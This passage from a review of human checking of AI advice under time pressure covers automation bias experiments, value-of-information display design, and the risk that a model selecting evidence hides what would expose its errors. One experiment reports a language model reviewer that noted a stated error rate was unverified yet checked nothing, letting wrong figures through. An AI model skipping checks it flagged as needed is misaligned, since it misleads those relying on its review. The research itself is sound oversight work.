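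Extra time may not be enough to undo anchoring. In a second experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, with 479 people, one group got 25 seconds when the AI had low confidence in its prediction and 10 seconds when it had high confidence. When the AI had low confidence and was wrong, this group was right 37.5% of the time, compared with 36.4% for people who always had about 18 seconds. Another group had the same 25- and 10-second limits but was also told whether the AI's confidence was low or high, and it was right 43.8% of the time. People who had 25 seconds and never saw the AI's prediction were right 61.8% of the time, so in these cases seeing a wrong prediction lowered accuracy much more than having a few seconds less did.

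The results of the two experiments may differ partly because the reversed predictions in the first were easier to catch. The researchers had picked students of medium difficulty whose outcomes the AI had originally predicted correctly. In the second experiment, the AI made the errors itself.

### Hurrying the first look or the second

People need to believe in their own answer to anchor on it. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 lay volunteers pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants decided whether both photos showed the same person, then saw the verdict of a simulated face recognition system and gave a final answer. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

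The system's help improved accuracy most when participants had seen the faces only briefly. A 2-second look probably left them unsure of their own answer, so they had less reason to stick to it. When the system was wrong, their accuracy fell at all three viewing times. The faces disappeared before the system's verdict appeared, so participants could check it only against memory. On average, they did worse with the system's help than the system did alone.

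The evidence that people rely more on the system under time pressure is limited. An earlier version of the experiment, with easier faces, showed the same pattern, but it was not statistically significant. The system also made only two errors at each viewing time, too few to estimate precisely how time pressure affects people's ability to catch them.

Cao and colleagues varied the time people had for a first look and for the final decision. The effect of a shorter first look depended on the task, while a shorter final decision made people less likely to follow the AI. So a deadline can have opposite effects depending on which stage it shortens. A person rushed at the start has no firm opinion to compare with the advice, while someone rushed at the end may have a firm opinion but no time to reconsider it.

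The aliens experiment fits this account only loosely. When participants answered first, the time limits hurried them in both stages, and overreliance rose slightly, from 36% to 44%. The effects of hurrying each stage may have partly cancelled out, but the experiment didn't measure them separately.

### Making people answer first

Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's advice is a form of *cognitive forcing*, which means designing an interaction so that people have to think before accepting a suggestion. Other forms delay the advice or show it only when the user asks. People who answer first have to look at the evidence at least once, and when the AI disagrees with them, they have a reason to look again.

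In the timed version of the second aliens experiment, the overreliance rate (the share of wrong or inferior recommendations that people accepted) was 44% among people who answered first and 59% among those who saw the advice first. Answering first took 14 seconds longer per alien, about a third more time. For every 100 aliens, 40 recommendations would be wrong or inferior. People who saw the advice first would accept about 24 of these, and people who answered first would accept about 18. Answering first would therefore prevent about six mistakes and take an extra 1,400 seconds, or roughly four minutes per mistake prevented.

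Four minutes is worth spending to avoid a fatal transfusion decision if the patient can wait, but not to avoid a slightly inferior product recommendation. The choice also depends on what else people could do with the time. In a 20-minute session, participants at these speeds would treat about 29 aliens if they saw the advice first and 22 if they answered first. In a crowded emergency department, that difference would leave seven more patients waiting.

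Answering first doesn't always have such a large downside. In two luggage-screening experiments, people had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray, whether an automated aid gave its advice before or after the inspection. The shorter limit lowered performance among people working without the aid. It also lowered performance among people working with the aid when the advice came before the inspection, but not when it came after. Even then, people working with the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

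The physician in the transfusion example could form a first opinion during the 91-second spoken report, before the software made a recommendation. Asking her to state it would take a second or two. By contrast, a driver with seven seconds to take over has no time to predict the car's recommendation.

Mastrianni and colleagues report that cognitive forcing can also make people less willing to accept AI advice, whether the advice is right or wrong, and that users find such systems less useful. A designer who measures only the overreliance rate will therefore miss the harm done when people reject correct advice, which matters especially when the AI is much better than its users.

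### Pathologists with ten seconds

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology professionals, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, a task from their own work. Laboratories need this figure because some genetic tests work only if a sample contains enough tumour DNA. If a pathologist overestimates the percentage, the laboratory may test an unsuitable sample and wrongly report that a mutation is absent.

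The experts first worked alone. At least two weeks later, they saw the same images again with estimates from a real AI model, which was very accurate on about half of them. In each round, half the images came with a 10-second countdown. Without AI, the experts' average error rose from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points when the countdown was on. With AI, it rose only from 11.7 to 12.2, a difference that could be due to chance.

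The researchers counted a case as automation bias when an expert first placed a sample on the correct side of a 25% threshold, then switched to the wrong side after seeing an incorrect AI estimate. This happened in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without. The AI also helped experts correct 29 earlier mistakes.

The 7% is hard to interpret. It is a share of all assessments, including many where the AI was right, so it understates how often experts gave up a correct estimate when the AI was wrong. But pathologists sometimes change their estimates without any advice, and nobody repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 reversals may have been ordinary inconsistency.

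When experts did follow the AI across the threshold, their average error was 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. This difference is the evidence that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, but it could easily be due to chance, because there were only 19 cases in each condition and the errors varied widely.

The evidence that hurried experts gave the AI more weight is firmer, because it uses nearly all the assessments. *Stuck on Suggestions*, a later analysis of the same experiment, measures this weight as

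reliance = |final − first| / (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

where "first" is the expert's unaided estimate. If an expert first says 20%, the AI says 40% and the expert ends up at 30%, reliance is 10 / (10 + 10), or 0.5. On average, it rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. In this example, that would move the expert's final answer from 29.6% to 30.8%. The effect was statistically significant, but a shift of about one percentage point would rarely change a decision unless the estimate was already close to a threshold.

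Time pressure kept the experts' answers closer to the AI's number, which fits the anchoring explanation. The experts had given their own estimates at least two weeks earlier and had probably forgotten most of them, so the AI's number was effectively the first answer they saw in the second round.

Differences between experts may matter more than the countdown. The researchers grouped the experts into four levels of experience, and each higher level was associated with a reliance score about 0.06 lower, a difference as large as the countdown's effect. The gap between the least and most experienced groups would be about three times as large. Only two of the 28 experts had less than five years' experience, so the estimate for beginners is uncertain. Experts who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, which is another reason not to treat a user's confidence as a sign of careful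 checking.

In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) used the same experiment to study cases where the expert and the AI make similar mistakes. Experts relied more on the AI when its estimate was close to their own earlier mistaken one. The countdown increased reliance overall but weakened this link, perhaps because hurried experts followed the AI whether or not it agreed with them. An AI estimate that matches a pathologist's own can therefore reassure them even when both are wrong, with or without a deadline.

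### When hurrying improves results

Hurried people can do better than unhurried ones if the AI they are checking is right often enough, because they interfere with it less. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes earlier research with conventional automation rather than AI. Operators with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure, they tended to follow it and did at least as well as the aid. In a separate experiment with a simulated drone, hurried participants also depended more on an automated aid, which helped when the aid was highly reliable and hurt when it was not.

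For a choice between two answers, the overall accuracy of a person working with an AI is

accuracy = r × a + (1 − r) × (1 − w)

where r is the share of AI advice that is right, a is the share of right advice that the person accepts, and w is the overreliance rate. In an invented example, hurry raises a from 85% to 92% and w from 40% to 60%. If the AI is right 95% of the time, overall accuracy rises from about 84% to 89%. If the AI is right 70% of the time, accuracy falls from 77.5% to 76.4%. Hurry makes no difference when the AI is right about 74% of the time.

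But the hurried person is a worse safeguard in both cases. With the more accurate AI, 1,000 cases would contain 50 errors. The unhurried person would catch 30 of them and the hurried person 20. A hospital that tracked only overall accuracy would see an improvement while ten more AI errors got through. If those errors are much more dangerous than the mistakes people make by rejecting good advice, the hospital could be worse off.

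### A countdown is not always a deadline

The clocks in these experiments did quite different things, and many of the participants had no expertise in the task:

| Experiment | Participants | What the clock did |
|---|---|---|
| Martinelli and colleagues | 24 trainee doctors, without AI advice | Limited the time for 20 of 60 questions |
| Swaroop and colleagues | 475 lay volunteers in two experiments | Recommended 60 seconds, with no penalty for taking longer |
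| Rastogi and colleagues | 526 lay volunteers in two experiments | Fixed the time per case, mostly at 10 to 25 seconds |
| Cao and colleagues | People without special expertise | Limited the first look and the final decision |
| Hua and colleagues | 129 lay volunteers | Removed the faces after 2, 5 or 10 seconds |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology professionals | Counted down 10 seconds, then restricted use of the screen |

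The evidence that the order of advice matters under pressure therefore comes mostly from people without expertise, on tasks where mistakes harmed nobody. Experts know more about the task and face higher stakes. They may also be more attached to their first answers, as the trauma clinicians seem to have been. The pathology experiment supports the idea that hurried experts move their answers closer to the AI's, but it always showed the AI's estimate before the experts' final answer, so it can't show whether making them answer first would help.

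Real deadlines also create pressures that a clock on a screen does not. Rosbach and colleagues point out that a pathologist's deadline usually comes from the number of samples waiting, not from a countdown for each one. The pathologist might also ask a colleague or leave a difficult sample until later, which participants in the experiment couldn't do. These differences could make checking under a real deadline better or worse.

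The aliens experiment is closer to a situation where a designer adds a clock to work that could wait. Participants faced no penalty for exceeding the recommended 60 seconds, yet those who saw advice first cut their average time from 76 seconds to 41, and their overreliance rate rose by 18 percentage points. A countdown can help a physician whose patient is bleeding, but it may just make a reviewer check less when handling an insurance claim that could wait.

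## Choosing which evidence to show when reading it costs time

A person with only seconds or minutes to check an AI's advice can read only part of the evidence, so someone has to choose which part to show. Horvitz and Barry (1995), in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, developed a way to calculate which data to show the NASA engineers who monitored the Space Shuttle's engines from the ground. The calculation weighs how much an extra piece of data can improve an engineer's decision against how much reading it delays that decision.

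If an engine seemed to fail while firing, the engineers had to decide quickly whether to continue, stop or redirect fuel to other engines. Continuing could destroy the Shuttle, and stopping too soon could force it to ditch in the ocean. The main screen was crowded with data on two large engines and three groups of small thrusters. Horvitz and Barry cite an experiment in which people surrounded by distractions could not reason about more than two concepts at once.

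The Vista project, which began in 1991, built software to help these engineers. The software used Bayesian networks, models that link each possible fault to the sensor readings it would tend to produce. This early kind of AI relied on experts' knowledge of the engines.

### Utility that falls with delay

The calculation needs a number, called a utility, for how good each outcome would be after each possible delay. The expected utility of taking action A after a delay t is

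EU(A, t) = Σ p(H | E) × u(A, H, t)

H is a possible state of the engine, such as a fuel leak or a broken sensor, and E is the data seen so far. The term p(H | E) is the probability of that state given the data, and u(A, H, t) is the utility of taking action A after delay t if the engine is in that state. The Σ sums over all possible states.

Experts have to supply the utilities. Horvitz and Rutledge (1991), in *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, elicited them for medical emergencies by asking a decision maker to imagine a treatment that would kill the patient painlessly with probability p and otherwise cure them instantly. The decision maker names the p at which this gamble is exactly as good as ordinary treatment starting at time t. If someone names 2% for treatment after 10 minutes and 3% after 20, the extra wait is as bad as a 1% risk of death, or about 17 chances in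 a million for each second.

Horvitz and Rutledge summarised such answers with simple curves. Utility can fall by a constant amount each second, u(t) = u(0) − ct, or by a constant proportion, u(t) = u(0) × e^(−kt), where c and k set how fast it falls. Other situations need a different shape. In *Time-Critical Action*, Horvitz and Seiver (1997) distinguish urgency from deadlines. Every delay adds to the loss in an urgent situation, such as treating a bleeding patient. With a deadline, such as a driver faces when approaching a wreck, delay causes almost no loss until a certain moment and a great deal after it.

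They also define the expected cost of delayed action as the utility of the best action now minus the utility of the best action after waiting until time t:

ECDA = max Σ p(H | E) × u(A, H, now) − max Σ p(H | E) × u(A, H, t)

Here "max" means choosing the action A that gives the largest total. A less probable problem can have the highest cost of delay. In an example from Horvitz and Seiver, an unconscious motorcyclist most likely has a permanent brain injury, which faster treatment would hardly improve, but a 10% chance of bleeding inside the skull makes immediate transport worthwhile. Vista's first prototype used the cost of delay to decide which possible faults to show the engineers first.

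### The value of revealing one more piece of data

The *expected value of revealed information*, or EVRI, is how much better an expert's decision becomes when the screen shows data that the computer already has:

EVRI(e) = V(E + e) − V(E), where V(E) = Σ p(H | F) × u(A*(E), H)

E is now the data on the screen, e is the extra data it could show, and F is all the data the computer has. A*(E) is the action that looks best to the expert from the displayed data alone, and V(E) is the utility the computer calculates for that action using all the data.

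In an invented example, stopping the engine has a utility of 70 whatever is wrong. Continuing has a utility of 100 if only a sensor has failed and 0 if the engine is failing. The screen shows a low pressure reading, which by itself puts the chance of engine failure at 60%. Continuing is then worth 40 on average, so an expert stops. The computer also has a record of how the pressure has changed. Including that trend lowers the chance of engine failure to 10%, which makes continuing worth 90 on average. Showing the trend would change the expert's decision and raise its value from 70 to 90, so the EVRI is 20. If the trend lowered the chance of failure only to 40%, the expert would still stop and the EVRI would be zero.

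EVRI ignores the time needed to read the data. The *net expected value of revealed information*, NEVRI, includes it:

NEVRI(e) = V(E + e, t(E + e)) − V(E, t(E))

The term t(E) is the time the expert needs to read E, and the utilities in V now depend on that delay. If the trend takes 10 seconds to read and every outcome loses 1 point per second, NEVRI is 20 − 10 = 10, so the interface should show the trend. At 3 points per second, NEVRI is 20 − 30 = −10, and the interface should hide it.

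The best display is the set of data with the highest net expected value of revealed information (NEVRI), but there are too many sets to compare, since twenty optional items give more than a million combinations. Horvitz and Barry suggest considering one item or one group of related items at a time. This is much faster, but it can miss two readings that are useful only together.

### Users who do not act as the model would

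NEVRI assumes that the user draws the right conclusion from whatever is on the screen. The *expected value of displayed information*, EVDI, replaces this ideal user with a prediction of what a real one would do:

EVDI(e) = Σ p(A | E + e) × U(A, t(E + e)) − Σ p(A | E) × U(A, t(E))

Here p(A | E) is the probability that this user takes action A after seeing E, and Σ sums over the possible actions. U(A, t) is the expected utility of action A after delay t, calculated from all the computer's data.

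Suppose a trainee who sees only the low pressure reading stops 80% of the time and continues 20% of the time. The average value is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 90 = 74. With the trend also on the screen, the trainee is less sure whether to stop and chooses each action half the time, for an average of 80. The trend adds 6 points but takes 10 seconds to read, so at 1 point per second its EVDI is 6 − 10 = −4. The same trend gave an expert a net gain of 10 points. A designer could hide the trend from trainees or teach them what it means.

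To predict what trainees would do, the Vista team asked experienced trainers to strip the full engine model of distinctions a trainee would not know. Even with a good model of someone's beliefs, the team had to guess how that person would act on them. Horvitz and Barry found EVRI more suitable for live missions, where only experts made the decisions, and thought EVDI more promising for training.

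### How the Vista displays changed

Vista had several versions of the panel for each engine system, from a compact summary to a detailed view. When the software inferred a problem in the left engine, that engine's panel expanded and trend data appeared at the side of the screen. Panels could also shrink to a summary when the engineers needed less detail, for example while the Shuttle was coasting in orbit. Each panel kept its place relative to the others, so the engineers always knew where to look. They could also open any data by hand.

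Vista-II went into service at Mission Control in 1993. When the chance of a fault passed a small threshold, it ranked the possible faults by probability and the possible actions by expected utility.

The level of detail in the expanding panels, which predate EVRI, depended on the inferred fault and on settings that the engineers had chosen in advance for each phase of flight. By 1995 only a prototype of the next version, Vista-III, used EVRI. For each reading, it calculated how much worse the decision would be if that reading alone were hidden, and it used the results to highlight important data in colour. Horvitz and Barry report that experts and trainees were enthusiastic, but they do not compare decisions made with and without the new displays.

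Later systems choose what to show in other ways. *Leveraging Eye Tracking to Prioritize Relevant Medical Record Data* describes software that predicts which intensive-care data a physician will need from what other physicians looked up. Data that physicians habitually overlook would presumably stay in the background. *Eyes on the Mission* (2026) studies a simulated drone-control display that guides operators' attention based on where they are looking. *SafeSpect* (2025) suggests that when a drone inspecting a building loses its GPS signal, the operator's headset could emphasise the drone's location and heading and hide how much of the building it has covered.

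*Dual-stage and Lightweight Patient Chart Summarization for Emergency Physicians* (2025) describes a summarizer that separates critical facts from details about the patient's current complaint. The paper scores each summary by checking its statements against the original record, which catches invented facts but not important facts the summary leaves out.

Some recent research measures the value of information more directly. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) estimates how much an AI's output could add to the information people already use in their decisions. In its experiment, people improved more with an AI that had more to add, and they also improved more when the explanation showed where that extra information was. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) uses a similar measure. In one of its tests, the underlying data contained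 a lot of useful information that people had not used, but the explanations added little on their own. A designer with room for only one might therefore do better to show the data than the explanations.

### A simplified example with three displays

Most designers have no model as detailed as Vista's, but they can do the calculation roughly. The invented example below simplifies NEVRI by assuming that every second of delay does the same harm and that reading has no effect except to catch errors.

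An AI is wrong 20% of the time and each uncaught error costs 100, so a person who never checks loses 20 per case on average. A summary takes 10 seconds to read and catches half the errors, which saves 10 per case. The full record takes 60 seconds and catches 90%, which saves 18. The net benefit of a display is

net benefit = q × L × s − c × t

where q is the AI's error rate, L is the cost of an uncaught error, s is the share of errors the reader catches, c is the cost of each second of delay, and t is the reading time.

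| Cost of delay per second | No evidence | Summary | Full record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 9.5 | **15** |
| 0.5 | 0 | **5** | −12 |
| 2 | **0** | −10 | −102 |

The full record is best when each second of delay loses less than 0.16, because it saves 8 more than the summary but takes 50 seconds longer to read (8 ÷ 50 = 0.16). The summary is best between 0.16 and 1, and above 1 neither is worth reading. A designer who compared the full record only with no checking would keep showing it until the loss reached 0.3 per second, even though the summary is better above 0.16.

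The AI is still wrong 20% of the time when neither display is worth reading, so the designer needs evidence that is quicker to read. A single reading that took 1 second and caught 15% of the errors would save 3 per case, so it would be worth showing even at a delay cost of 2.

Reading times also vary between people. At a delay cost of 0.5, the summary is worth nothing to someone who needs 20 seconds to read it. A hard deadline has a more abrupt effect than a delay cost. With a 30-second budget, nobody can finish the full record, however low the delay cost is.

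Checking can also lead people to reject correct advice. To account for this, the designer subtracts (1 − q) × r × M, where r is the share of correct advice that the reader rejects and M is the harm from each wrong rejection. Suppose M is also 100, and people reject 5% of correct advice after reading the summary and 2% after reading the full record. The summary then saves 6 per case instead of 10, and the full record saves 16.4 instead of 18. The full record is now best until the harm per unit of delay reaches about 0.21, and the summary stops being worthwhile at 0.6 instead of 1. If the summary led people to reject more than 12.5% of correct advice, it would do more harm than good even if reading it took no time.

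### Readers who misjudge the AI

The calculation uses the AI's real error rate, but people decide how much to read based on the error rate they expect. Someone who thinks the AI in the example is wrong 2% of the time would expect checking to save only a tenth as much. At a delay cost of 0.12 per second, they would read nothing, even though reading the full record would have a net benefit of 10.8.

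Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, tested this effect with language models as reviewers rather than people. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short financial briefs drafted by another AI. Each brief contained nine figures, and the reviewer could look up the company accounts behind them. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes lost and each missed error as 10 hours lost. At those rates, checking all nine figures is worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error.

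In the main comparison, 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When the instructions gave the true rate, the model did some checking in all 40 reviews and no errors got through. When the instructions gave the rate as 3%, the model checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained a wrong figure. Using the time values in the instructions, the false rate saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to missed errors. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of the 40 reviews with this warning, the model wrote that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

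The reviewer mostly followed the arithmetic in its instructions, so we can learn little from the experiment about people, who rarely get such exact figures. Lijo cites an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people did weigh the effort of checking against the stakes. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found that people who trusted an AI more also accepted more of its answers, though accepting the answers may itself have increased their trust. Expected reliability only partly explains overreliance, because the students in Skitka's simulated cockpit relied too much on a conventional aid whose reliability they underestimated.

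Advice can also reduce reading when people judge its reliability correctly. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) models someone who receives AI advice and then decides how much more information to gather. Advice never makes the final decisions worse on average if only two states are possible, such as ill or healthy, but it can when there are three. In the paper's example, a treatment helps patients with one condition a little, helps those with another a lot, and harms those with a third. Without advice, the decision maker would gather diagnostic information first, but advice can make them sure enough to stop gathering information that would have improved their decision. This mathematical result shows that the harm is possible, but not how often it happens. The model also counts only the quality of the decision, and the person may still be better off overall because of the effort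 saved.

### When the model that chooses the evidence is wrong

The main objection to Horvitz and Barry's method is that it uses the same model to choose which evidence to display and to recommend an action. That model supplies the probabilities p(H | F), which determine how good each action is. If the model is wrong, the software may hide the evidence that would expose the error.

Suppose the Shuttle engine in the earlier example is failing and its temperature is rising, but the model wrongly infers that the temperature sensor is broken. It calculates a 10% chance of engine failure, which makes continuing worth 90 and stopping worth 70. An engineer who has seen only the pressure trend would continue, but would stop after also seeing the temperature. The software therefore calculates an EVRI of −20 for the temperature reading and leaves it off the screen, so the engineer continues and the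 engine fails.

The same thing happens with other numbers. Once the data on the screen lead an expert to the action that the model recommends, no further evidence can have a positive EVRI, because the model scores every change of mind as a loss or no gain. Irrelevant evidence scores zero, and evidence that would lead the engineer to reject a wrong recommendation usually scores below zero. More evidence can still have a positive EVDI, but only if it makes the user more likely to choose an action that the model rates as better.

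Horvitz and Barry suggest that, to save reading time, the software could search for the smallest set of data that points to the recommended action. This display would be quick to read but almost useless for checking the recommendation, because the software would have selected the data for agreeing with it.

Vista's engineers could open hidden data by hand, but an engineer has to suspect a problem before looking for it. Vista's highlighting left everything else on the screen, but highlighting can draw attention away from the rest. Patterson and Kunar (2024) suggest in *The message matters* that marks drawn directly on a mammogram may capture attention and so worsen overreliance on a computer aid.

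Horvitz and Barry recognised that their models could be incomplete or inaccurate. They wanted future versions to estimate how confident the software should be in its diagnosis, and to account for when a person was likely to understand the situation better. This estimate helps only if it falls when the model is wrong. If a fault is missing from the model, the software may confidently diagnose the most similar fault that the model does include.

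### Possible remedies

One remedy is to always show a fixed core of raw data, whatever the model calculates. Horvitz and Barry describe such displays, in which the software can add to a standard set of readings. A fixed core would have helped in the temperature example only if it had included the temperature, so people who know how the model might fail should choose what goes in it. The core also takes time to read in every case. If it adds 3 seconds and each second of delay causes a loss of 0.5, the loss is 1.5 per case. If each error causes a loss of 100, the core is worthwhile only if it helps people catch at least 1.5 extra errors per 100 cases.

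Mammography has used a stricter version of this remedy. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* explains that the FDA required radiologists to interpret digital mammograms before seeing the computer's marks, and not to disregard suspicious areas that the computer had left unmarked. This keeps the marks from influencing the radiologist's first look, but it takes the full reading time, so it is unsuitable for a decision that must be made in 30 seconds.

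Another remedy is to show the strongest evidence against the recommendation. The software could find some of it with the same calculation, because the reading with the most negative EVRI is most likely to make an expert reject the advice. In the engine example, the screen could show the high temperature with a note that the software has classed the sensor as broken. The engineer could then compare the reading with another sensor's. This remedy would not reveal evidence that the model leaves out, so it works best alongside a fixed core.

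The closest test of these ideas comes from Google DeepMind, although it involved no emergency. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to judge whether sentences written by an AI were accurate. A second AI searched the web, selected quotations and reached its own verdict. The main analysis covered 280 sentences on which this assistant had low confidence and was right only about 60% of the time. Different groups saw different parts of its work:

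| What people saw | When the assistant was right | When the assistant was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results and selected quotations | Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% | No significant change (61.5% to 64.0%) |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | Accuracy rose to 86% | Accuracy fell significantly |
| Two opposing cases, one for each verdict | No significant change | No significant change |

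Evidence chosen by an AI can therefore help people even when the AI's conclusion is wrong, at least if the screen doesn't show that conclusion. Showing arguments for both sides prevented overreliance but did not help, and Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored them. A single contrary reading would be quicker to take in than two complete arguments, so it could still help.

People in this experiment could also search the web, so the assistant's output was not their only evidence. They took about four minutes to rate each sentence, far longer than many urgent decisions allow. In a later round, when the pool of raters had more experience, the quotations no longer helped significantly, and the full output with verdict and confidence made people less accurate than they were without the assistant. A display that suits new users may therefore need testing again once they have experience.

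A designer can also use a separate method to choose the evidence. Irons and colleagues showed some people three passages from the source article, picked by a standard word-matching search, and showed others a language model's explanation of why the answer was appropriate. The people who saw the passages caught significantly more wrong answers. The search still used the AI's answer as its query, so it could have missed a passage that contradicted the answer in different words.

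Finally, the screen can show which information is missing. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that this might have prompted the clinicians in their trauma experiment to consider waiting for more findings before deciding, and that software could help a team choose which finding to obtain next. They have not tested either idea, and a list of missing findings also takes time to read. The list would be most useful if it were short and named findings the team could obtain quickly, such as whether the patient's abdomen is tender.

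## Forms of evidence that can be checked quickly

The same fact may take one second or one minute to check, depending on how the screen presents it. Suppose an AI system that monitors a hospital's blood results sends a doctor this alert about a woman with kidney disease: "Dangerously high potassium. Give insulin and glucose." High potassium can stop the heart, and insulin lowers it by moving potassium from the blood into cells. But this patient's potassium is normal, and the reading is high only because red blood cells burst in the sample tube and released their potassium. The treatment could make her blood sugar and potassium dangerously low.

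The alert could come with any of these kinds of evidence, listed roughly from the fastest to the slowest to check:

| Form | What the doctor compares | What it can expose | What it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare recommendation | The advice with what she already knows | Advice that is absurd for this patient | Anything she doesn't already know |
| Confidence figure ("92%") | The figure with the level at which she would act | Cases the system rates as doubtful | Confident errors |
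| Highlighted value (6.8 in red) | The value with the normal range | Advice that doesn't fit the value | A false value |
| Trend graph (4.4 this morning, 6.8 now) | The latest value with earlier ones | An implausible jump | The cause of the jump |
| Short reason ("high potassium, weak kidneys") | Each step with what she knows | A false fact or faulty step | Facts the reason omits |
| Marked image region or quoted source (the laboratory's note: "sample haemolysed", meaning that red cells burst) | The advice with the original material | Advice that misreads the source | Contrary evidence elsewhere in the image or document |
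| Full record | The advice with everything on file | Contradictions anywhere in the file | False entries and facts nobody recorded |

The order is approximate, because a long reason can take longer to read than a short quotation. Clinicians in the alert studies described earlier took about 5 to 7 seconds to respond to a brief recommendation. The three radiologists who read abnormal chest X-rays with marked regions had median times between 5 and 15 seconds. Those times include making the decision, and the tasks differ too much to rank fairly. A designer who needs a reading time for a highlighted value or a trend graph should time users on the actual screen.

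### Confidence figures

A confidence figure is quick to read, but it is not independent evidence, because it comes from the same system as the advice. In the potassium case, the software calculates both its advice and its confidence from the false value of 6.8. It could show 92% confidence because the value is so far above normal, and that figure would not help the doctor discover the damaged sample.

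Jain and colleagues calculated confidence for the fact-checking assistant discussed in the previous section by running the model 50 times on each sentence, discarding badly formatted outputs and taking the most common verdict. The confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict, so if 40 out of 50 valid runs agreed, it was 80%. This measures how consistent the model is, so a model that misread a source the same way every time would have 100% confidence in a wrong answer.

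A confidence figure can still help sort cases. The AI's confidence was fairly well calibrated, so verdicts with 80% confidence were right about 80% of the time. On its own, the AI judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly. Jain and colleagues then let people decide the 280 sentences on which its confidence was 62% or lower, and kept the AI's verdicts on the rest. Accuracy rose to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when people also saw the AI's search results and selected quotations.

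Showing the AI's confidence to the people doing the checking worked less well. On sentences the AI got wrong, people who saw its verdict and its low confidence did worse than people working without help. When people saw only the verdict, any drop could have been due to chance. An accurate "low confidence" label therefore doesn't reliably make people sceptical.

Sorting by confidence also means that people don't check errors the AI was confident about. Judging from the published percentages, the AI got about 236 sentences wrong. Only about 111 of these were among the 280 sentences that people reviewed, so more than half of its errors went unchecked.

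### Numbers, shapes and trends

Highlighting an abnormal value saves the doctor from searching for it. But the software uses a limit to select values, so it may not highlight a potassium level that has risen quickly from 3.6 to 4.9 and is still in the normal range. A trend graph would show that rise. It would also show the jump from 4.4 to 6.8 in the false alert, which should make the doctor question the sample, although kidney failure can also raise potassium quickly.

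The best format can depend on how much time people have. Coury and Boulette (1992), in *Time Stress and the Processing of Visual Displays*, tested this with a conventional display rather than AI. Twenty people learned to identify the state of a simulated system from four readings. Half saw four numbers, and the other half saw a four-sided shape whose corners moved with the readings. By the end of training, people took an average of 3.7 seconds with the numbers and 1.8 seconds with the shape. The researchers then limited each person to all, half or a quarter of their own average time:

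| Time allowed | Correct with numbers | Correct with the shape |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 98% | 93% |
| Own average time | 90% | 81% |
| Half of it | 88% | 80% |
| A quarter of it | 58% | 73% |

The last row understates the advantage of the shape, because people who saw it were already faster, so their time limits were shorter. With about 0.9 seconds to look, people were right 58% of the time with the numbers and 80% with the shape. That limit was a quarter of the average time for people who saw the numbers and half for people who saw the shape. Under the strictest limit, more than half the errors in both groups were failures to answer in time.

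The shape worked best when the readings clearly pointed to one state, and people using it made many more mistakes when the readings were close to the boundary between two states. With the numbers, accuracy hardly depended on how clear the case was until time became very short. Coury and Boulette recommended showing both formats, which would let an operator use the shape in a hurry and the numbers for a borderline case. Their participants identified the system's state themselves and had no advice to check, but a doctor comparing an alert with a set of vital signs faces a similar choice.

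### What makes a reason slow to read

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) measured which kinds of complexity slow people down. The researchers recruited 900 people online and analysed the 367 who passed practice questions and didn't take extremely long over any one question. Participants saw rules that supposedly explained a computer's choice of food or medicine for aliens. For example, an alien who is grumpy on a rainy day might get dairy products or vegetables. Participants predicted the computer's choice, checked a suggested choice against the rules, or worked out whether changing one fact would make a difference.

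Newly defined concepts slowed people down most. Each one added about 6 seconds, so going from one concept to five added more than 20 seconds. Each extra line of rules added about 1 second, and each extra item in a rule's conclusion added about 2 seconds. The effect of length was statistically significant in only one of the two versions (food and medicine), however. Repeating the same condition in several rules had no significant effect.

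People were also 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept each time than when they defined it once and then used its name. So a doctor would probably check "potassium above 6.5 and weak kidneys" faster than the shorter "meets criteria for risk group C", because she would have to look up the definition of group C elsewhere on the screen.

None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. But Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed and set no deadline, so people could take longer over a complicated explanation. If a doctor has 15 seconds, an explanation that takes an extra 20 will go unread or lead to mistakes. Checking a suggested choice also generally took longer than predicting the choice from the rules, so designers can't assume that supplying an AI's answer saves people time.

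### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Explanations can reduce overreliance if they make checking much easier than doing the task alone. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only its answer, and others also saw its route highlighted on the maze.

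Highlighting the route made no clear difference on small and medium mazes. It reduced the share of wrong answers that people accepted on the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares. A written route ("left, up, right") contained the same information but didn't help, presumably because people had to trace each step themselves. Offering 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct answer also reduced overreliance.

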